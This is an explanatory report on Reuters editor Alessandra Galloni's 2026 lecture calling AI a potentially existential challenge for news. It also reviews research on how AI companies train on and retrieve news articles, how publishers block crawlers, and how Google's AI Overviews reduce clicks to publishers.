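# The Reuters editor-in-chief's 2026 warning that AI could be an existential threat to journalism

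## What Galloni said in Sydney in July 2026

In a lecture in Sydney on 21 July 2026, Alessandra Galloni, editor-in-chief of the news agency Reuters, called AI a "potentially existential challenge" for news organisations and said that "our journalism should be licensed, not taken". News organisations and AI companies have argued since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 over who may use journalism, on what terms and at what price. AI companies use news articles to build their systems and to answer questions about current events. Many publishers object that these companies take their work without permission and draw away paying readers.

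The Andrew Olle Media Lecture honours an ABC broadcaster who died of a brain tumour in 1995 at 47. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, hosts the lecture at its Sydney studios, and the ticket money goes to a cancer charity. According to radioinfo's *Alessandra Galloni to present the 2026 Andrew Olle Media Lecture* (2026), Galloni is an Italian national who studied at Harvard and the London School of Economics and joined Reuters in Rome in 1996. She later spent 13 years at the Wall Street Journal and returned to Reuters in 2013 to edit its Southern Europe bureau. In *Alessandra Galloni on how to restore trust in news*, a talk she gave in 2018 as the agency's global news editor, she said there is "no glory in being fast and wrong". She became editor-in-chief in 2021, the first woman in the job in the agency's 175 years.

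Galloni had ties to the ABC's leadership when she spoke in Sydney. In the full transcript, published in radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe* (2026), she thanks Kim Williams, the ABC's chairman, who until the previous December had also chaired the company that protects Reuters' independence. Her deputy, Simon Robinson, was about to become the ABC's head of news.

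She was also the first person from a news agency to give the lecture, which helps explain her proposals. News agencies sell news mainly to other media and to businesses. Reuters has about 2,600 journalists in 165 countries and supplies newspapers, broadcasters and financial institutions. It also runs a subscription website, but most people see its work in other organisations' newspapers and bulletins. Financial clients often want something plainer than a story. According to *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), Galloni told a conference in March that much of what they get is news from press releases, such as company results and central bank statements. A newspaper that loses its readers to a chatbot loses its business. An agency could sell its news to the company behind the chatbot, but it would still lose customers if its newspaper clients went broke.

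### Models, training and retrieval

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. It writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step what is likely to come next.

The model gains this ability through training, before anyone uses it. Software goes through a large body of text, including news articles, and has the model predict each next piece. It compares each prediction with what the writer wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After a very large number of adjustments, the numbers contain a good deal of information about language and the world, but none about events later than the newest text in the collection.

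Retrieval fills that gap. When someone asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents, possibly including an article from that morning, and passes their text to the model with the question so that the model can base its reply on them. Engineers also call this grounding. The reply, called an AI answer, may appear in a chatbot or at the top of a search page. It may summarise several publishers' articles so fully that the reader has no reason to open any of them.

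An AI company needs archives when it trains a new model, but it needs fresh reports every day for retrieval. Those reports are most of what a news agency sells.

### The argument of the lecture

Galloni began by citing figures indicating that a tenth of news consumers worldwide now get news from AI chatbots. She said "the fear is" that AI companies will go on expropriating what journalists have gathered and using it to train their models, "largely without consent or compensation". Revenue and audiences that newsrooms have earned go to technology companies instead. She called this "a plunder that will undermine original reporting into the future". Original reporting means gathering facts first-hand rather than rewriting what others have published.

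Readers leave when an AI answer gives them the news, and for current events that mostly happens through retrieval. Training a model on an article does not by itself take readers away from it. Galloni left out retrieval when she described the fear, though she came closer to mentioning it later, when she said that AI companies acknowledge the value of good journalism for "training and grounding their models".

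As her other evidence that the companies need journalism, Galloni cited a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that it could not train models without copyrighted material. This admission is weaker than it sounds in a lecture about news, because copyright covers nearly everything people have written in recent decades, including forum posts and novels. Galloni did add the words "in general".

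Galloni spent much of the lecture on the expense and danger of original reporting rather than on AI. An armoured vehicle for Ukraine costs Reuters $250,000, a generator for Kyiv or Baghdad $50,000, and safety gear such as anti-ballistic vests $1 million a year. The agency chartered passenger planes to get more than 100 staff and family members out of Kabul. It keeps 70 people working in Ukraine and Russia. Four of Galloni's Reuters colleagues have died in conflict zones in five years: Danish Siddiqui in Afghanistan, Issam Abdallah in Lebanon, Ryan Evans in Ukraine and Hussam al-Masri in Gaza. Galloni said AI cannot do most of this work.

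This explains why a report from Kyiv costs far more to produce than to copy. But Galloni gave no figures for the newsroom's total budget or for what AI companies pay, so her audience could not judge how much of the cost licences might cover. She also described threats to reporting unrelated to technology companies. The White House had shut the Associated Press out of official briefings, and the US government had just subpoenaed New York Times journalists. If original reporting shrinks in the coming years, AI will be one of several causes, and its share will be hard to measure.

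Galloni's remedy was to sell the news, as Reuters has done since its founder set up in London in 1851. She argued that if a growing share of people will get their news through AI systems, there is "no principled reason" to refuse AI companies as clients, provided that they properly represent, attribute and pay for the reporting. Proper representation means that the client may not alter the editorial meaning of a report, and that Reuters can demand a correction if it does. Attribution means naming the publisher whose reporting an answer uses. She then used the phrase "licensed, not taken" to explain fair payment, in a passage about Reuters' own contracts. The phrase has since circulated as a slogan for the whole industry.

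Reuters has already signed such contracts, and near the end Galloni spoke of what newsrooms owe to "the AI companies that are now paying us for our content". Reuters's parent company, Thomson Reuters, also builds AI products. In March, Galloni said it spends $200 million a year on them, as Roush noted.

The plan gives an unwilling AI company no reason to sign. Reuters can cut off a newspaper that stops paying for its service, but it has much less hold over a company that can copy Reuters stories from its clients' public websites, unless a court or a parliament steps in. Galloni said that the outcome of the New York Times's lawsuits against technology companies would matter to everyone in the room, and she mentioned that the Australian prime minister had promised legislation a week earlier.

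Galloni called AI a "force multiplier" for reporters, and Reuters uses it with human checks before publication. Her last proposal was that competing newsrooms share what they learn about it, such as how they caught an AI-generated fake before it aired or recognised a synthetic voice on a source's phone call. She compared this to Volvo letting other carmakers use its three-point seatbelt for free, and to the security staff of rival news organisations, who already warn each other about dangers in places like Kyiv and Khartoum.

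### From "potentially existential" to "existential"

The word "existential" appears once in the transcript, as "potentially existential". It comes at the end of a list of older problems: two decades of losing advertising to social media platforms, the spread of misinformation, and people avoiding the news. Galloni did not define the word or say which newsrooms would close first or how soon, and she never stated outright that journalism's survival depends on payment from AI companies.

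The coverage was blunter than the lecture. Farid (2026), in *AI an existential challenge for news, media chief warns*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP, kept "potentially" in the text, but the headline omitted it. He also described Galloni's approach as "adapt-or-perish", a phrase she did not use. Katz (2026), in *Reuters Editor Warns AI Poses ‘Existential’ Threat to Journalism*, written for the American entertainment site TheWrap, wrote that AI could pose the threat "if publishers aren't fairly compensated". That condition is a reasonable inference from the lecture, but Galloni did not state it herself.

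Katz also quoted her as saying, "Without reliable, independent journalism, democracy suffers," and that "without a sustainable business model, journalism itself is at risk". Neither sentence is in the transcript, and it is unclear where she said them. She may have said them in the panel discussion after the lecture or in an interview. She may also have departed from her script, because the published text and the reported speech do not match word for word. Farid quotes her as saying "we have to find ways to use it responsibly", while the transcript has only "we have to use it responsibly". It is therefore safest to treat the line about democracy as something TheWrap attributes to her, not as part of the lecture.

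On the same day as Katz's report, the trade site Talking Biz News ran the lecture's passage on databases and document searches under the headline *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting* (Roush, 2026). From the headlines alone, a reader could have thought the two pieces covered different speeches.

### Sulzberger's speech in Marseille

Some of the bleakest language in Galloni's lecture came from a speech that A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, gave seven weeks earlier, on 1 June 2026, at the World News Media Congress in Marseille. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, he accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". His newspaper is suing OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity. The word "existential" was also in use at the congress before Galloni's lecture. The Media Leader's *New York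 Times publisher warns journalism faces its ‘Napster moment’* reported an audience of more than 1,300 delegates from 60 countries and described a unanimous view there that journalism had reached "an existential turning point".

Galloni quoted Sulzberger as warning that technology companies are "hijacking the public square", leading to a future in which a wellspring of democracy dries up. In his own text those two phrases are several sentences apart. Between them, he says that the companies "strip-mine news websites" and repackage what they find, "not just once during the training process, but countless times every single day", and so take the audience and the revenue. Galloni's version omits this daily use, which connects the two claims because it competes with the newspaper.

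Sulzberger mainly compared data with the other things AI models need. Companies pay for talent, computing equipment and energy, but he estimated, from the few deals whose size is known, that creators of the data receive less than half of 1 per cent of private AI investment in the United States. That investment was nearly $350 billion in 2025, so creators would have received less than about $1.75 billion. The estimate is rough because, as he admitted, the contracts are not public. The size of the investment does not show what news is worth to a model, but it makes it hard to argue that the industry cannot afford to pay.

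He also responded to the AI companies' defences. To the claim that licensing is too slow and costly, he replied that data centres are slower and costlier. He rejected the appeal to fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission, saying it does not cover copying that produces a substitute. Some companies warn that paying for content would mean losing to China, but he thought that abandoning intellectual property would weaken America more. To the claim that models take only facts, which nobody can own, he answered that a chatbot has those facts only because its maker copied whole articles, and that the copying lets it use the protected wording too. This answer is more awkward, because he did not dispute that the facts themselves are free for anyone to use. That is a greater worry for an agency whose product is largely facts than for a newspaper, which also sells style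 and analysis.

He was much less enthusiastic about licensing than Galloni. He called licensing deals reasonable, and The New York Times has signed one, but he doubted that the money would make up for lost readers and revenue, and many smaller organisations have had no offer at all. He thought AI companies had the stronger bargaining position because they had already taken the content and meant to use it regardless. So he urged publishers to assert their rights, lobby legislators and act together, while admitting that his own paper's lawsuit had taken two and a half years and cost more than $20 million. He also told them to "be a destination first", meaning that they should get readers to come to them directly. Reuters can follow that advice only in part, because most of its readers reach its work through its clients. Galloni's plan suits a company with thousands of contracts and long experience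 of enforcing them better than it suits a local paper with neither.

The Nation (2026) found it surprising that the Marseille speech drew so little public reaction, given that the audience had a commercial interest in what Sulzberger was asking for.

### Reactions in Australia

After the Sydney lecture, the ABC presenter Hamish Macdonald chaired a discussion between Galloni and the heads of four media companies: Hugh Marks of the ABC, Michael Miller of News Corp Australasia, Jane Palfreyman of the public broadcaster SBS and Matt Stanton of Nine Entertainment. radioinfo published Galloni's full speech and part of a speech by a young data journalist who had won the Olle scholarship, but none of the panel's remarks.

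Australia's media regulator reports that, of their companies, News Corp had signed licences with AI companies by July 2025, and Nine and the ABC had drawn up internal AI guidelines and tools (ACMA, 2026). Stanton gave a warning much like Galloni's at Nine's annual general meeting, eight months before she spoke. *Nine CEO warns AI threat is reaching 'D-Day' for Australian journalism* (Lee, 2025) quotes his complaint that "we're paying for journalism, but the revenue is flowing elsewhere".

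The warmest response came from the News Media Coalition, a trade body that counts Reuters among its founding members. Its *Primary source, on the ground* (2026) complained that most coverage had focused on AI and overlooked Galloni's account of what original reporting takes. She had said that her journalists have "the training, judgment, and access to report what is actually happening". In the coalition's *Reuters Editor-in-Chief echoes NMC on primary source journalism*, its chief executive, Andrew Moger, picked out the word "access". Newsrooms can provide training and judgment, he said, but access depends on governments, public authorities and event organisers. The coalition was promoting its own policy framework on this subject, so its enthusiasm is no surprise. Moger's point still limits what licensing can do, because payment from an AI company won't get a reporter back into a White House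 briefing.

Local journalists asked sharper questions. On the day of the lecture, Nine cut 30 jobs in its publishing and print divisions, as Farid reported, and it had recently signed a licensing deal with Microsoft. On a media programme on 2SER, a Sydney radio station, Hannah Ferguson of Cheek Media, Scott Mitchell of Lamestream Media and Daanyal Saeed of the news site Crikey asked why newsrooms keep getting smaller if AI is bringing publishers new revenue. One round of redundancies does not refute Galloni, since the Microsoft money may be small and Nine might have cut more jobs without it. But she argues for payment on the basis of what original reporting costs, and her conditions apply only to the AI company, so a publisher can spend the fee on something other than reporters.

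## How AI companies use news articles

An AI company can use a news article, such as a Reuters report on a central bank's unexpected interest rate rise, both for training and for retrieval. Reuters has much more bargaining power when the company wants today's news for its answers than when it wants text for training.

### From web page to training data

Training an AI model on news articles starts with copying them. Crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, find new articles through lists that news sites publish for other software to read. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs a news crawler and gives away what it collects. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed the whole news collection from August 2016 to April 2026 in *Infini-News* and counted 1.36 billion articles.

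A copied web page contains menus, advertisements and code as well as the article, so software has to extract the article before training. Some programs follow hand-written rules about each site's layout, which someone must revise whenever the layout changes. A language model can do the job without such rules, but according to *news-crawler-LM* (2026), it needs much more computing power and is not very precise.

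Developers usually remove duplicates next, which matters a lot for agency copy because hundreds of client websites may carry the same Reuters report. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept the duplicates so that researchers could study how stories spread between outlets.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model learns to predict. The average article in the Common Crawl collection is 879 tokens long. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained small experimental models on 100 billion tokens each, so one average article would have supplied about one part in 114 million of a model's training data.

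### What the model keeps

After training, the company could delete its copy of the article and the model would work as before. If many articles reported the rate rise, the model probably retains that fact, and perhaps something of how reporters write about central banks. *FictionalQA* (2025) explains that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising verbatim any document that contains them.

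Language models also lack the capacity to store all the text they are trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could store. The limit was about 3.6 bits for each parameter (one of a model's internal numbers). If that held for a model with 100 billion parameters, far larger than any they tested, it could store about 45 gigabytes. The Common Crawl news collection alone is roughly 4,000 gigabytes of text. It would not fit even after heavy compression, so the model could not keep most of the wording.

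Models still memorise some passages word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, identifies repetition as a main cause, since models seldom memorise text that appears only rarely in the training data. In one experiment it describes, models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained without them. Larger models memorise more. A model is also more likely to continue a passage word for word if the user supplies a long stretch of its opening.

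The results vary widely from one work to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that one of Meta's large Llama models had memorised about 39 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* but less than half a per cent of *A Little Life*. A model of similar size from the Chinese company DeepSeek had memorised under 1 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*.

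The same unevenness appears in news. Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, compared articles that the New York Times had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI with an arbitrary sample of its older articles. Commercial models reproduced the listed articles much more fully, so the newspaper's examples are a poor guide to how often a model repeats an ordinary article. The researchers also could not obtain the near-exact passages of 2,000 characters that the newspaper had reported, possibly because OpenAI had since changed its models. An agency report published on hundreds of client sites is more likely to be reproduced than an article on one site, unless the developer has removed the duplicates from the training data.

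### From a question to an answer

Suppose that, on the afternoon of the rate rise, someone asks a chatbot whether their mortgage will cost more. The model finished training months ago and contains nothing about the decision. Software turns the question into one or more search queries and runs them against an index, a searchable catalogue that a crawler has built in advance and keeps up to date. The software takes the most promising pages, from stored copies or by fetching them again, cuts them into passages, and picks those closest to the question in wording or meaning.

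The system puts those passages into the prompt, the text the model replies to, together with the question and usually an instruction to rely on the passages and name their sources. Replying does not change the model's internal numbers, so the system has to supply the passages again when another person asks about the rate rise.

Publishers see little of how AI systems use their articles. At a forum summarised by CHORUS (2026), a scholarly publishing organisation, speakers discussed SPUR, a framework for measuring this use. It distinguishes between pages that a system retrieved, used in its answer, cited, displayed to the reader, or led the reader to open. Publishers' visitor statistics mainly capture the last of these.

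### Why fresh news is easier to sell

A developer needs a huge amount of text to train a model, but the text can be old. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a project that extracts billions of tokens from historical newspapers. If Reuters refuses to sell its archive, the developer can still use text from other suppliers and anything it copied earlier. It may also find the same facts in an encyclopedia.

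To answer a question about this afternoon's rate rise, an AI system needs a report from this afternoon. A publisher can withhold new reports if it withdraws its consent, so it can keep selling access and charge by use. Speakers at the CHORUS forum expected continuing access to matter more than one-time training licences, although they thought the economics were unsettled. They were discussing scholarly journals, but the case is stronger for news because it goes out of date in hours, while journal articles stay useful for years.

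Even so, publishers have less control over fresh news than it seems. Competitors can rewrite a Reuters report within minutes, and a search program that cannot open the Reuters site can use the public pages of Reuters clients instead. The agency's position is strongest with material that nobody else has and in the first few minutes after publication, when its financial clients already pay for access.

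### Is journalism "disproportionately valuable"?

Galloni told her Sydney audience that AI companies themselves admit good original reporting is "disproportionately valuable" to their models, both in training and in retrieval. She named no company that had said so in the transcript radioinfo published. The only supporting statement she cited came from OpenAI and was about copyrighted material.

A House of Lords committee studying large language models asked how developers might build them without copyrighted data. In written evidence, OpenAI (2024) called it "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression". Its examples include blog posts, scraps of code and government documents, but not news. The evidence is dated 5 December 2023, three weeks before the New York Times sued the company.

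Elsewhere in the same answer, OpenAI mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. It described its talks with rights holders as a way to get material it could not otherwise access and to display content beyond what copyright law otherwise allows. This would have supported Galloni's argument better because it shows that OpenAI wanted something from publishers that it could not just copy, though it does not show that news is worth more than other text.

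#### What news adds to training

Fan and colleagues directly tested the value of news for training. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 per cent. They then removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut roughly another 4 per cent. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of the three versions and gave the models the same tests. The scores below are percentages. The last column comes from 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles.

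| Training text | Average on ten general tests | New York Times questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

Removing the news made almost no difference to general ability. The loss on the New York Times questions is so small that chance could explain it. In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had been trained without the blocked sites and continued its training with some of those sites' news articles added. It scored 64.6 per cent on questions drawn from Reuters articles, against 65.1 per cent without the added news. Medical text, however, did help on medical questions.

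The researchers explain that the same facts, and often the same words, appear on other sites. They looked for runs of 50 words or word pieces that matched New York Times articles and found them in 0.354 per cent of the documents in the full collection. After they removed the sites that block crawlers, the figure was still 0.267 per cent, largely because other sites had republished the newspaper's work. This is bad for news agencies because their business is supplying articles for others to republish.

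The models were very small, and the tests mostly covered settled knowledge rather than recent events. The models trained without the blocked sites were also worse at resisting false claims designed to mislead them, which the researchers linked to the lack of newspapers in the training data.

A Norwegian experiment also supports Galloni. The government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities obtained books and newspapers with the rights holders' consent. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text that excluded publishers' protected books and newspapers. They then continued its training on different additions, for the same number of steps each time. Adding newspapers raised the average score across 28 tasks by 6.37 per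 cent and adding non-fiction books raised it by 3.22 per cent, while adding fiction lowered it by 1.40 per cent. The newspapers had fewer words than the non-fiction books (9 billion against 12.4 billion), so "disproportionately valuable" is a fair description of this result.

Some of the 6.37 per cent may come from the extra training itself, because the original model had none. But the team also trained two models from scratch for equal lengths of time, and the one with access to all the protected books and newspapers scored 6.73 per cent higher. The publishers' newspapers made up about 11 per cent of the words in that model's data.

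The advantage nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model already trained mostly on English. Either the amount of earlier training mattered more than the quality of the added text, or Mistral's developers had already used similar material. The researchers could not tell which, because the company does not disclose its training data. News seems to help most when a developer has little other good text, as in a small language, so the finding is less useful to an agency whose largest market is English.

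After seeing the results, some Norwegian rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the team share its models. In response, the team removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the dataset it had planned to release, and the replacement models performed about as well.

#### How often AI answers cite news

The available evidence on retrieval is mostly citation counts. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), news media account for 28.8 per cent of all citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, found hardly any news outlets among the 25 most-cited websites. Government sites received 33 per cent of the citations within that group and Wikipedia 15 per cent. The two results are compatible because news citations are spread over many outlets, 676 in the Chinese count, and few outlets receive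 enough to reach a top 25. The share of news citations also depends heavily on what the researchers asked, since some factual questions rarely call for news sources.

Some AI systems take a large share of their news citations from a few outlets. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 20 outlets received 67.3 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, against 31.9 per cent for Google's. A publisher in OpenAI's top 20 therefore has much more to withhold from the company than one its models rarely cite.

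None of these counts measures how much worse the answers would be without news sites. A chatbot could read the central bank's own statement about the rate rise, but there may be no public document about a missile strike in Kyiv until a reporter has written one. Galloni's claim is therefore strongest for grounding answers about events that only reporters have witnessed, and much weaker for training.

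### How a publisher can refuse

Publishers usually opt out of AI crawling with robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists crawlers by name and the pages each one should not visit. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data adds a rule against GPTBot, the company's training crawler. Some AI companies use a different crawler for search, so a publisher can refuse the training crawler and still appear in search answers.

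Crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file, which is only a request. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, a large study cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), tested different rules on a university's websites. Crawlers obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and those that gather pages for AI search rarely checked the file at all. The study covered only one institution's sites, so the rates may differ for news sites.

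A new robots.txt rule also doesn't affect copies that were already collected. Common Crawl obeys the rules in force on the day it visits, and it keeps what it collected before a publisher objected. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model from Switzerland whose developers applied publishers' objections to older copies too. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list, they deleted its pages from their data, including pages from years when the site had allowed copying. Robots.txt doesn't require other developers to do this.

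Blocking at the network level is firmer because the publisher's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognises the crawler and does not send the page. The same equipment can also be used to charge for access. It usually identifies a crawler by its stated name or internet address, so a crawler that poses as an ordinary reader may still get through.

For *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), researchers visited news and misinformation sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see whether the sites would block them. Fewer sites blocked these visits than had rules against crawlers in robots.txt. Misinformation sites were also less likely than reputable ones to have such rules. If crawlers obey the rules, a larger share of the text they can collect will come from less reliable sites.

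Neither method works well against Google. The AI summaries in its search results use pages collected by Googlebot, the same crawler that gathers pages for ordinary search. A separate setting, Google-Extended, lets publishers keep their pages from being used to train Google's Gemini models, but it does not cover the summaries. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to avoid the summaries also drops out of search, so some regulators have moved to require a separate opt-out.

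### What happened to publishers that blocked

Blocking spread quickly after mid-2023. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large newspaper websites and found that about 75 per cent blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The share was below 60 per cent among the 500 largest news sites and below 10 per cent among leading retailers. The number of articles in Common Crawl's news collection has fallen since peaking at 18.1 million in November 2022, and Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest that blocking may be one reason.

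Zhao and Berman also asked whether blocking affected visits. Newspapers blocked at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in traffic at a site that had just blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not. Within six weeks, traffic at the blocking sites was about 7 per cent lower than the comparison predicted. Fewer crawler visits do not seem to explain the drop, because the estimate was similar in a panel that records American households' browsing. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 had made no other change to robots.txt around that time.

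The three estimates match, but the finding is less solid than that agreement makes it seem, because only one of the three traffic sources gave a result clearly different from zero, with a plausible range of about 1 to 13 per cent. Over a longer period the estimates stayed negative, but after about 20 weeks they were no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no decline for news sites ranked between 101 and 500 by traffic.

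It is also hard to explain how blocking could drive away so many readers so fast. Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking GPTBot cannot remove a newspaper from a model that has already finished training, and chatbots sent publishers few readers in 2023. Something else that happened at the larger newspapers around the same time may have caused part of the fall, although their traffic had shown no unusual trend before they began blocking.

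The main analysis ends in May 2024, when Google introduced its AI summaries, so it does not measure what a publisher would lose by blocking crawlers now. Some newspapers had stopped blocking them by then, and others stopped later that year.

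## Whether AI answers cost publishers readers and income

Publishers can lose readers to chatbots, which people choose to open, and to AI Overviews, the summaries Google often puts above its search links whether or not the user wanted one. Galloni's usage figures cover only chatbots, but most of the evidence of lost readers concerns Google.

### How many people get news from AI

Galloni said the share of news consumers who use chatbots for news had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a year, to a tenth, and was 16 per cent among people under 35. Her source was the Digital News Report 2026, an annual international survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the report's chapter on chatbots, supports her account. Weekly use for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent, an increase of about 43 per cent, but because both numbers are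 rounded, the actual increase could be anywhere from 27 to 62 per cent. The share is 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest.

The survey counts anyone who used a standalone chatbot for news in the past week, whether they asked one question or got all their news that way. Only 1 per cent of respondents called AI their main source of news, a figure Galloni left out. But she correctly warned that her numbers were "almost certainly undercounts", because they omit Google's summaries and the AI built into news apps and phones.

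The global average also combines very different national figures. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. In South Korea, the share doubled in a year to 14 per cent, according to Lee's *구글 AI 검색이 답을 주면, 언론은 무엇으로 사나* (2026).

People who use chatbots for news mostly read a lot of news already. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 per cent use chatbots for news, against 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. Across 45 markets, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42 per cent of users), ahead of getting the latest news (35 per cent). Some of this use may add to ordinary reading rather than replace it, but the survey cannot separate the two. Galloni also cited the finding that only 20 per cent of people trust news from AI answers. The figure is low mainly because of people who do not use chatbots, of whom 17 per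 cent trust such news. Among users, 44 per cent do, so distrust may not hold people back for long once they try a chatbot.

Google's summaries reach far more people, more than 2 billion by the company's count in July 2025. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed browsing data shared by 900 American adults and found that 58 per cent had made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. Google has since added AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search that it says more than a billion people use each month.

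### From an AI answer to lost income

When Google's summary satisfies a reader, the newspaper behind it shows her no advertisement and gets no chance to sell her a subscription. For a site that lives on visits, five numbers multiplied together give a rough monthly loss:

*monthly visits × share from search × share of those searches that show an AI answer × fall in clicks × revenue per visit*

A hypothetical site would get 10 million visits a month without AI answers and earns 2 cents from each. Both numbers are round assumptions, since publishers rarely disclose what a visit earns. Search supplies 25 per cent of the visits. PPC Land reported that the chief executive of Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, gave this share for his company. An AI answer appears on 42 per cent of searches and reduces clicks on those searches by 38 per cent. Both values come from a field experiment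 by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*.

Search then brings the site 2.5 million visits, of which 1.05 million come from searches that now show an AI answer. The site loses 38 per cent of those, or 399,000 visits. At 2 cents a visit, they are worth $7,980, about 4 per cent of the site's monthly income of $200,000. If the site earned 5 cents a visit, it would lose more money but the same share of its income.

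Doubling any one of the five inputs doubles the loss, so the input that varies most in practice matters most. Condé Nast once got more than half its visits from search. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The widest range is in how often Google shows AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run in the United States over 40 days in spring 2026. Overviews appeared on 7.5 per cent of the political searches and 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others constant.

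| Input | Lower value | Monthly loss | Higher value | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits from search | 25% | $7,980 | 50% | $15,960 |
| Share of searches with an AI answer | 7.5% | $1,425 | 64.7% | $12,293 |
| Fall in clicks | 38% | $7,980 | 89% | $18,690 |

Using the higher rather than the lower figure for the share of searches with an AI answer makes the estimated loss nearly nine times as large. Changing the other two inputs roughly doubles it. The 89 per cent figure is a worst case from a company that wants the regulator to act.

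Google shows fewer overviews on news topics than elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7 per cent of trending searches. At that rate, the example site would lose 1.3 per cent of its income instead of 4. The loss would be 0.7 per cent for political searches alone and higher for business and finance, where 26.2 per cent of searches showed overviews. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects. The Reuters Institute found that in Britain, searches for the latest on the Iran war brought up a row of news articles, while searches for background brought up an overview, so explainers are at greater risk than breaking stories.

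That protection is a policy that Google can change. It was also inconsistent in the trending searches. On the day of the Artemis II moon launch, overviews appeared on 32.1 per cent of them. The overall rate is far below the 42 per cent in the field experiment partly because half the sample was about sport and many searches were only a word or two long.

A publisher that entered all its Google traffic in the formula, rather than only its search traffic, would greatly overstate its loss from AI Overviews. Much of that traffic comes from Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones that involves no search. The firm NewzDash analysed more than 400 news publishers and found that Discover supplied 67.5 per cent of their Google traffic and web search 27.4 per cent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%*.

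The formula leaves out two things that would make the loss larger. First, some people now ask a chatbot and never reach a search page. Second, Agarwal and Sen argued in a later article that a visit can be worth more than the advertising revenue it brings in, because some visitors subscribe or come back directly, and the publisher learns what its audience wants.

### What happens to clicks

People in Pew's browsing panel clicked a result link in 8 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The figures reflect actual behaviour, but they do not show that the summaries caused the difference. Google decides which searches get a summary, and searches with short factual answers might have led to few clicks even without one.

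Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw the overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American desktop users, who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for two weeks. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

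When Google offered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who could not. This is the 38 per cent fall used in the formula. The share of searches that ended without any such click was 72 per cent with the overview and 54 per cent without it. When Google offered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. A June revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent, according to PPC Land.

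The overview was at the top of the page more than 80 per cent of the time, and there it reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. It had no measurable effect lower on the page, although Google may place it there for different kinds of question. The first ordinary result lost about half its clicks, so the publishers that had worked hardest to rank first had the most to lose. Links inside the overviews did little to make up for this, producing only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

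This study is the strongest evidence available that AI answers divert readers, but it covers websites in general and has no separate figure for news. It also leaves out phones, where a summary can fill the whole screen. The researchers recruited active internet users through a platform for paid surveys.

A third group of 295 people got AI Mode for every search. They clicked through to other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with ordinary Google. Many of them quit or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, so those who stayed may have been unusually happy without links. In a second randomised experiment, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University assigned some of 1,100 American Google users to search only in AI Mode. Lee reports that their click-through rate also fell, by 18.8 percentage points.

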